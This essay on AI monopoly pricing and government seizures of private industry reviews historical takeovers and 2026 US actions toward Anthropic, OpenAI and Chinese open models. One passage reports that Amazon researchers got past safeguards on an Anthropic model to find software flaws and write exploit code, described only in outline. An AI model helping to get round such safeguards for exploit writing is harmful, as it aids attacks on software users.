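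The market for reasoning models came closest to having a single supplier in late 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 are the only ones Du lists for that period, and both cost $15 per million input tokens. DeepSeek then released R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and science, at $0.55. In the second quarter of 2025, OpenAI charged $10 for o3, a third less than for o1 but about 18 times the price of R1. By then Anthropic had released a version of Claude that could reason step by step, at $3, so OpenAI also faced competition from a closed model. OpenAI's lead lasted only months, which gave customers little time to become dependent on the company.

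A lasting monopolist would probably charge more than today's closed developers do. Customers would then save more by switching to an open model, and some who now use closed models might do so. But prices alone would not show whether the monopolist was keeping its best model for its own staff.

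## When governments have taken control of private production

If no open copy restrains a monopolist, a government may still take over its production. Governments have taken over railways, telephone networks, coal mines, a mail-order retailer and, in July 2026, Britain's last working blast furnaces. In most of the American cases, the owners got their property back within three years.

### Railways, telephones and radio, 1917–1920

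American railways could not cope with the traffic of the First World War. By December 1917 loaded freight cars were stuck for miles outside the eastern ports, and the companies, used to competing, had failed to pool their cars and routes. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December under a 1916 law that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the network through a new Railroad Administration, and most of the companies' managers stayed on under him.

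In March 1918, Congress set the yearly rent paid to each railway company at its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government raised wages faster than freight rates and lost more than $1 billion. Railway unions wanted the government to buy the lines, but Congress returned them to their owners on 1 March 1920.

The government took over the telephone and telegraph lines next. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, had argued for years that the state should own these networks because they were natural monopolies, meaning that one network could serve everyone more cheaply than several. He got his chance in the summer of 1918, when telegraph workers threatened a wartime strike against Western Union. Congress authorised a takeover in July, and the Post Office took control at the start of August.

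In practice AT&T's managers went on running the telephone system. The government guaranteed the company's interest and dividends, and Burleson approved higher charges. After a year the government returned everything to the owners. It had controlled most of a near-monopoly and done nothing to weaken it, and in 1921 Congress made it easier for telephone companies to merge.

The US government took the most control in radio. In April 1917 the Navy took over almost every commercial station under the Radio Act of 1912 and shut down amateur stations. It later bought most of the coastal and ship stations of American Marconi, a subsidiary of the British company that led the industry. Congress refused the Navy's request for a permanent monopoly, and private operation resumed in 1920. By then naval officers had persuaded General Electric not to sell its best long-distance transmitters to Marconi. General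 Electric instead set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919 to take over American Marconi, with foreign ownership capped at 20%. RCA soon controlled most of the important American radio patents, so the government's effort to end foreign control had helped create a private monopoly at home.

### Plants seized over labour disputes

During the Second World War, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman ordered dozens of seizures, mostly because a strike had stopped production or an employer had defied the War Labor Board, which settled labor disputes. Roosevelt at first relied on his powers under the Constitution. In June 1943 Congress gave him explicit authority in the War Labor Disputes Act, which also required the government to return a plant within 60 days of restoring normal production.

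Most seizures changed little about daily operations. An official posted a notice, raised a flag and told the managers to carry on, and the company usually kept its profits. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1951 that the 1943 seizure of the coal mines had been a real taking of property. The government had to pay one small company, Pewee Coal, about $2,200 to cover extra pay the government had ordered for the miners.

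Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department-store company, resisted harder than most. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused the board's order to extend a union contract, and workers at the Chicago plant went on strike in April 1944. The Commerce Department took over the plant, and when Avery would not leave his office, two soldiers carried him out. The department left after about two weeks, once the workers had voted for the union. Avery kept defying the board, so in December the Army seized company properties in several cities and stayed until October 1945.

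A district judge ruled that the Army's seizure was illegal because selling shirts and furniture was not war production. An appeals court disagreed, and the Army withdrew before the Supreme Court could decide. Montgomery Ward had plenty of competitors. Roosevelt acted because he feared that other employers would defy the board if Avery got away with it.

### Factories the government built itself

Japan's conquest of South-East Asia in early 1942 cut off about 90% of America's natural rubber. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to a leading synthetic process through its agreements with the German chemical group IG Farben, so one private company controlled access to a material that every truck and aircraft needed. The government left Standard Oil in private ownership, but in an antitrust settlement that March, the company agreed to license its patents free of charge for the rest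 of the war.

The government then spent about $700 million on 51 plants and paid oil, chemical and tyre companies to run them. The companies shared their technical knowledge, and by 1945 the plants were making about 70,000 tons a month. Congress authorised their sale in 1953, and private firms bought most of them in 1955. The government did not have to compensate any owners, because it had owned the plants from the start.

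Aluminium is a better test of how a government treats a monopolist. Until 1941 Alcoa was the only American company making the metal from ore, and aircraft makers depended on it. The government paid for new smelters and hired Alcoa to build and run many of them. After the war it sold or leased the smelters mainly to two other companies, Reynolds and Kaiser, and Alcoa's share of American production fell to about half. Courts had already found that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market, but the sale of the smelters did more than the lawsuit to create rivals because it supplied production capacity, which patents alone would not have done.

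### The state monopoly on atomic energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the clearest American example of a peacetime state monopoly over a new technology. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs. The act set up a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it exclusive control of almost the whole field.

- Materials: the commission owned all fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer the ore.
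- Plants: only the commission could own facilities that made fissionable material in significant amounts.
- Inventions: nobody could hold a patent on a weapon or on a process useful only for making fissionable material. The Act cancelled existing patents of this kind and promised compensation.
- Information: data on weapons, on the production of fissionable material and on its use for power was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private scientist with no government money. Passing it on with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty.

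Private companies remained heavily involved as contractors. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, for instance, and Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. But they worked for the commission and could not sell the product to anyone else.

Congress could do this without taking much from private owners because the government had paid for nearly all the research and plants during the war, at a cost of about $2 billion. AI developers have raised their money privately and serve millions of customers, so applying the same law to them would displace owners and users that the atomic program did not have in 1946.

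Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954. By then the Soviet Union and Britain were building power reactors, American companies wanted to enter the business, and secrecy had not stopped the Soviet bomb. The new Act let private companies own and run reactors under licence and allowed patents on nuclear inventions other than weapons. For the first few years, the commission could make the holder of an important patent license it to others, to keep early contractors from turning their head start into private monopolies. The government kept ownership of the fuel and leased it to reactor operators until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. It sold its uranium enrichment business in 1998 and still controls the making of nuclear weapons.

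### Why the steel seizure failed

Truman lost the best-known seizure case. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most US steel mills, hours before a planned strike over wages. He argued that a stoppage would endanger soldiers. The companies' presidents kept running the mills for the government, but the companies sued.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman on 2 June. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from the Constitution or from an act of Congress, and that neither allowed this seizure. Two laws let the government take over plants or property in some circumstances, but Truman had not followed their procedures. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving the government a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. The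 mills went back to their owners after eight weeks, and the strike began at once and lasted 53 days.

Courts now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He judged a president's power by what Congress had done:

1. If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest, because it includes everything Congress can delegate.
2. If Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on the circumstances.
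3. If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at "its lowest ebb". He can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and Congress cannot take away.

Jackson thought the steel seizure went against the will of Congress. Under his test, a president who wanted to seize an AI company would be in a strong position with a statute and a weak one without it, even in wartime. But Congress can act fast, as it did in 1918 when it authorised the telephone takeover within weeks of the strike threat.

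### What a president can do now

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is the tool American officials mention most often. The original Act let the government requisition private property, but that power lapsed in 1953. The remaining powers let the government direct and pay for production, but not take over a company.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains how the Act lets the government compel companies, which the defence secretary had just threatened to do to Anthropic. The government can require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's, and the Pentagon routinely does so. The government can also make a company accept a contract and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but have barely used it since, so courts have had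 little chance to rule on its limits. A company that refuses an order risks criminal penalties.

The main dispute is over whether the government can demand something a company does not already make. Some agencies think it can, but Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who finds no clear basis for that in the Act's text. The regulations normally let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply. The Act also forbids wage or price controls unless Congress separately approves them. A president could use it to make a monopolist fill the government's orders first, but not to lower the price for other buyers.

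The supply powers in the Defense Production Act (DPA) let the government lend money, buy goods in advance and pay for new equipment. In October 2026 the administration used DPA money for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026) and announced more for fuel refining (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026). Grabow complains in *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general way to subsidise industries they favour. The government could use the same powers to fund a rival to a monopolist, much as it once paid for smelters.

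Under the agreement powers, competitors can make joint plans for national defence with some protection from antitrust law. Trump invoked this part of the Act for munitions in June 2026, during the war with Iran, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports. Such agreements could help AI companies share safety or security measures, but they could also make it easier for rivals to collude.

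Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 is better suited to seizure. It lets the president take possession of a plant that refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces, and it is one of the two laws whose procedures Truman did not follow. Congress wrote it for articles and materials, so a company that sells a software service would have a good argument that it doesn't apply.

Emergency economic powers mostly concern foreigners. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The president can take ownership of such property only in more serious circumstances, such as an armed attack on the United States. The law would help a president cut off a company's foreign investor or customer, but it gives no general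 power over an American company. The Supreme Court has also grown suspicious of broad readings of such powers. Rozenshtein notes that it recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, partly on the principle that Congress must speak clearly when it grants very large powers.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts normally set this at the price a willing buyer would have paid. If the government takes a business temporarily, it owes a fair rent and sometimes more. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha from 1942 to 1946, and the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry* (1949) that the owner could also claim for the customers it had lost in the meantime.

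The US government pays less when it gives orders without taking possession. In 1942 it closed most gold mines to free miners for other work, and the Supreme Court later ruled that it owed the mine owners nothing. This distinction is less clear for trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court accepted that trade secrets could be property, so an AI developer forced to hand over its weights might well have a claim to compensation.

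A monopolist would be expensive to buy, because its market value includes the monopoly profits that investors expect. The firm in the pricing example sells 100 million units a year. At a margin of $9 it earns $900 million a year, and if buyers pay ten times yearly profit, it is worth $9 billion. If an open copy has cut the margin to $2, it is worth $2 billion. A government that waited for an open copy could therefore buy the company for much less, though it would also have less reason to do so.

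Patents are easier to override. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, the government or its contractors may use a patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot get a court order to stop the use. Congress extended this rule to contractors in 1918, after the Navy warned that patent suits were holding up war production. In 2001, during the anthrax attacks, officials hinted that they might buy generic versions of the antibiotic Cipro under this law, and Bayer roughly halved its price to the government. But the law covers only use by or for the government, and AI developers rely more on secrecy than on patents.

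### British Steel, 2025–2026

Britain offers the most complete recent case, from the government's first order to full state ownership. The Chinese group Jingye bought British Steel out of insolvency in 2020. In March 2025 it said it was losing £700,000 a day, turned down £500 million of state aid towards cleaner furnaces, and began consulting staff on closing the country's last two working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) records that officials at first advised ministers to let the furnaces close, having found "no affordable solution". Then they learned that someone was cancelling or diverting orders of raw materials. Because a blast furnace that cools is very hard to restart, ministers had days to decide whether to intervene.

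Parliament met on a Saturday, 12 April, and passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* in one day. The Act lets a minister direct a steel company to keep its equipment in use. If the company disobeys, or seems likely to, the minister may enter the site by force and do anything the company could do. Managers who defy a direction can go to prison for up to two years. The minister may pay compensation but does not have to, and can recover the government's costs from the company as a debt.

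Jingye kept all the shares but lost control. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and the company accounts, and British Steel appointed an interim chief executive two days later. Government officials and advisers from the accounting firm EY oversaw the work. By the end of January 2026 the government had spent £377 million, or about £1.3 million a day. That was nearly double what Jingye had said it was losing, although some of the money went on restocking raw materials. Production still missed its target almost every week, partly because the equipment was old, according to the National Audit Office. Steel customers such as Network Rail, which gets 80% of its steel from the company, avoided a sudden loss of supply.

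After the government failed to agree a sale, the *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* became law on 15 July, and ministers took ownership of British Steel that night. Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026) reports that a minister told the Commons an independent valuer would decide what Jingye was due, and "that could be nil". A loss-making company may have little market value, but Jingye says it invested more than £1.2 billion, according to Kirka's *'British Steel now belongs to the British people'* (2026). *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the company has opened consultations under an investment treaty between Britain and China. Arnoldi's *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (2026) reports that, in a statement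 on 25 August, Jingye called compensation "the minimum that is owed to a responsible enterprise" and warned that Britain's conduct might deter other international investors.

### Nexperia, 2025–2026

The Dutch government had a harder time with Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. It let him block or reverse the company's decisions. He feared that Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, would move technology and production out of Europe. Days later an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes suspended Zhang and put the voting rights of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent administration.

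China responded in October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages most of the chips the company makes in Europe. Honda and other carmakers had to halt some production, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. China lifted the ban after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of the month. In November, the Dutch government gave up its powers over the company, which it had held for about seven weeks, as a "show of goodwill".

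Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management. Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026) names an interim chief executive and a court-appointed director among those in charge. Meanwhile, the Chinese unit stopped obeying head office, and head office stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs it makes into finished chips.

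The dispute was still growing in November 2026. Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's own Chinese unit for damages it put at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). The court then placed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) adds that the court's appointees are seeking buyers for a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the appointees have proposed splitting off the Chinese operations, but the appointees deny planning to divide the company.

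The Dutch state could take control of the head office and the European factories but not of a plant in Guangdong. Any government that tried to seize an AI company with data centres in several countries would face the same problem, although the United States would have an advantage over the Netherlands if most of the company's chips and staff were in the United States.

### The American stake in Intel

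In August 2025 the US government bought about 9.9% of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that Congress had approved for Intel but it had not yet received. The government paid $20.47 a share, below the market price, and agreed to take no board seat and to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories.

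Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China, but Tan kept his job. The deal gave the government partial control of Intel without seizing it. Intel once dominated the market for computer processors, but by the time the government bought its stake, the company was losing money and had fallen behind its Taiwanese rival TSMC in manufacturing.

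### What sets off a seizure

| Case | Immediate trigger | Was the owner a monopolist? | Who ended up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917 | Wartime congestion | Only on some routes | Owners, after 26 months |
| Telephones, 1918 | Threat of a wartime telegraph strike | Nearly | Owners, after 12 months |
| Radio, 1917 | War, then fear of British control | Marconi led the market | Private firms, after about 35 months |
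| Montgomery Ward, 1944 | Defiance of a labour ruling | No | Owners, after two weeks and then about ten months |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | A new weapon | No private owner | The state, with private reactors from 1954 |
| Steel, 1952 | Threat of a wartime strike | No | Owners, after eight weeks |
| British Steel, 2025 | Planned closure | Only blast furnaces in Britain | The state |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Fear of a foreign owner's plans | No | Court appointees |

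In these cases, governments took control because supply was about to stop, because the owner was foreign or defiant, or because the technology was a weapon. War made these reasons more urgent. None of the governments stepped in because a private company was charging too much. When American governments objected to monopoly itself, as with Standard Oil, Alcoa and Bell, they sued under antitrust law.

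Monopoly still mattered indirectly. Ministers could not let the Scunthorpe furnaces go cold partly because Britain had no others. They had let Tata Steel close its furnaces in Wales a year earlier, when Scunthorpe was still running. A stoppage does more harm when there are fewer substitutes, so a government will act sooner to prevent it. An open-source copy that customers could switch to would remove some of the pressure to intervene.

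This pattern has exceptions. In 1870 Britain nationalised its private telegraph companies in peacetime, after businesses and newspapers had complained for years about high charges and poor service, and it paid the owners twenty times their yearly profit. In 1956 Egypt took over the Suez Canal, which was also a monopoly, but the company was foreign and President Nasser wanted its tolls to pay for a dam. Outside the United States, then, a company's being a profitable monopoly has sometimes been reason enough for a government to take it over, especially when foreigners owned it.

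The list is also biased because it includes only cases in which a government acted, so it doesn't show how often governments considered a seizure but found an easier way to get what they wanted. Alcoa and Standard Oil suggest that this was common, since each controlled something essential to the war effort, cooperated and stayed private. Based on these cases, an AI monopolist that supplied the government reliably would be more likely to get a contract or face an antitrust suit than be taken over. A takeover would be much more likely if the company cut off the armed forces, nearly collapsed or seemed likely to come under foreign control.

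## What governments have done to AI companies and open models

Past governments were quick to seize a company that defied them in wartime or threatened to stop supplying something essential. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its Claude models. The US government threatened to compel the company, then excluded it as a supplier. In June the government imposed an export order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for 18 days. The government has not taken operating control or ownership of any leading AI company.

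| Date in 2026 | US government action | Step of intervention | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic | Compulsory orders | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic instead |
| March | Exclusion of Anthropic from Pentagon supply | Pressure through contracts | Courts blocked one order and upheld another |
| June | Export licence requirement for two Anthropic models | Release approval | Lifted on 30 June, with a right to reimpose it |
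| June | Request to limit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to approved customers | Informal release approval | OpenAI complied, then sold the model more widely |
| July to November | Discussion of measures against Chinese open models | Would limit permission to use copies | No ban |
| September | White House accord with AI companies | None, because it is voluntary | Companies police themselves |
| November | Rule on remote use of advanced chips | Export control on production capacity | In force since 16 November |

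### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a later court opinion.

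Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic kept refusing. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could mean either of two orders. One would make Anthropic supply Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same model on different terms, and the Act lets a president attach conditions when allocating a service. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the product and that no customer got Claude without them, so the government was ordering a new product. Rozenshtein thought the Act's broad wording arguably favoured the government here.

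The other possible order would make Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restraints. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to order. The FBI relied on a general procedural law, so the government would have a stronger case under an Act that expressly allows some compulsion. But Anthropic could also argue that its training choices are a form of speech, a question the courts haven't settled.

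Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth didn't need to win that argument if the threat alone made Anthropic give way. He also pointed out that Hegseth was contradicting himself by calling Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain while claiming that the military needed its product badly enough to compel delivery.

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because it had other suppliers. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. If Anthropic had been a monopolist, excluding it would have left the armed forces without a comparable model, and the government would have had a much stronger reason to order the company to supply its own. Competition therefore made it easier for the government to punish Anthropic but gave it less reason to take control of the company.

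### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth announced in late February that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he formally did so on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged its use of each in a different court.

The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" could compromise a national security system. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had used it illegally. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The court permanently barred the Pentagon from enforcing the designation.

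The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's order under this law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude might constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery, and that the government did not have to show hostile intent. The Pentagon had skipped steps that the law requires before it excludes a supplier, but the judges considered this a harmless error. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

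Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons for it afterwards, and pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for hacking (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

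If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can use its buying power against a company whose conditions it dislikes. The order does not stop Anthropic from selling to anyone else, and defence contractors have to remove its products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The power would do much more damage to a company that depended on defence work than to one that hospitals and banks could not do without.

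### The June export order

President Trump signed his executive order on voluntary testing of powerful models on 2 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it withdrew both models from everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

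Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and used the model to identify software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a specific program and fix its flaws, and that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

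Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders could not compare the government's evidence with Anthropic's. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so commercial rivalry is not a very convincing explanation for Amazon's warning.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter.

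The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order applied to foreigners from every country, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence use the models made possible. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

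It is less clear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Claude. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. However, Claude's users receive its answers without ever seeing its weights. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations and has said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

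Commerce could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a rival can use the answers to train a copy. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States still does not cover finished programs. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was novel and uncertain. Writing in *Lawfare*, Rozenshtein was somewhat more favorable to the government. He found the framework "at least facially plausible" and contrasted it with the legally dubious supply-chain designation.

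Export law fits the transfer of a weights file better than a chat service, because the file is the technology itself. But the regulations exempt widely disseminated software, which gives developers of open models a defence. The Biden administration had written a specific control on model weights, with an exception for published ones, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. The government's power over closed models was therefore doubtful, and its power over models that anyone could already download was possibly weaker.

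In a letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives questioned the department about this inconsistency. They asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, also had the ability that worried officials in Fable, and whether the department had consulted other agencies, as the law on emerging technology requires in some cases. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no such review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

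### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, after the White House asked it to limit the release. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

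Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. Spencer Fane says Anthropic also agreed to let officials test frontier models before release and to set aside computing power for joint research.

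Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. His letter did not define a breach or promise the company notice, a hearing or an appeal. He wrote on social media that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That is hard to reconcile with the executive order, which disclaimed any mandatory licence.

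GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale at a published price when Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July, so the limits on OpenAI's model apparently lasted only a few weeks. That same week, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. The report relied on two anonymous sources, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

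In this way the state can take over a monopolist's power to refuse customers while the company keeps its shares, managers and prices. Unapproved customers are in much the same position whether the company or the state refuses them. In June an approved company could use Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own software while its unapproved competitors had to wait. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on American decisions.

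### Proposals for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% levy that AI companies would pay in stock. The administration held its own talks with the AI laboratories, and OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake. Both ideas remained proposals, unlike the government's purchase of Intel shares in 2025.

If the shares carried ordinary votes, a government with half of them could block any shareholder resolution. A 5% holder would have little say unless it negotiated special rights. Neither stake would lower prices by itself.

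A large stake could make the government less keen on open copies. The monopolist in the pricing example earns $900 million a year without competition and $200 million when an open copy forces its price down. A government entitled to half the profit would receive $450 million in the first case and $100 million in the second, so it would lose $350 million a year because of the copy. With a 5% stake, it would lose only $35 million and be much less tempted to protect the monopoly.

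### Chinese open models

The US government has so far discouraged Chinese open models without banning them. In April the White House issued a memo on distillation, and its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". The State Department then began raising the issue with other governments.

Officials considered stronger measures after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. The options included limits on government purchasing and warnings about cybersecurity, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios. The year before, the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. Americans need a licence to supply organisations on the list, and adding the laboratories could also have cut off American companies'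 access to their technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could impose sanctions on companies it found guilty of theft through distillation.

AI companies joined the debate publicly in an open letter on 24 July, and there were reports of private lobbying for restrictions. Developers of closed models would have gained from a ban, but so far there isn't one. The White House left open models out of its August framework for frontier AI. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation.

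By then a ban would have disrupted many American businesses. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, published in Hindustan Times. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service agent, and the makers of the coding tool Cursor built one of their models on a version of Kimi. Even a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

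In November officials were discussing a milder measure, which would require companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Three people told Reuters the aim was to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. Airbnb said it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran the Chinese ones only through approved providers in the United States. Running a downloaded model on American servers keeps customers' data away from the model's developer, but John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argued that other risks remain.

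A ban on Chinese open models would raise prices by an amount that depended on how close the remaining open models came to them, and on whether enough hosts could run those that remained. In the pricing example, an open copy worth $8 to buyers holds the monopolist's price to $3. If the government banned that copy and the best remaining one was worth $6, the monopolist could charge $5. The remaining models would include American ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Reflection AI's Beam.

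### Controlling the chips behind the copies

A rule of 16 November could do more to weaken future open models than any of these proposals. The United States already bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power in other countries. The new rule requires data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify the end users. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) adds that sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now face extra licensing requirements.

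Kratsios had alleged that Moonshot used restricted chips in Thailand. If Chinese laboratories depend on rented servers of this kind, the rule could make it harder to train a successor to Kimi K3. The rule does not affect models already released.

The effect will depend on enforcement. Having to identify a customer doesn't mean having to turn it away, and a company that uses an intermediary may be hard to identify. Since 2024, American investigators have been looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The House has passed a bill that would give the government a firmer legal basis by explicitly extending export controls to remote access.

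The Commerce Department justifies the rule as a way to stop China from getting around existing controls. The rule could also help the leading closed American developers, even if the government's only concern was China's armed forces, because a longer capability lag would give them more time to charge high prices.

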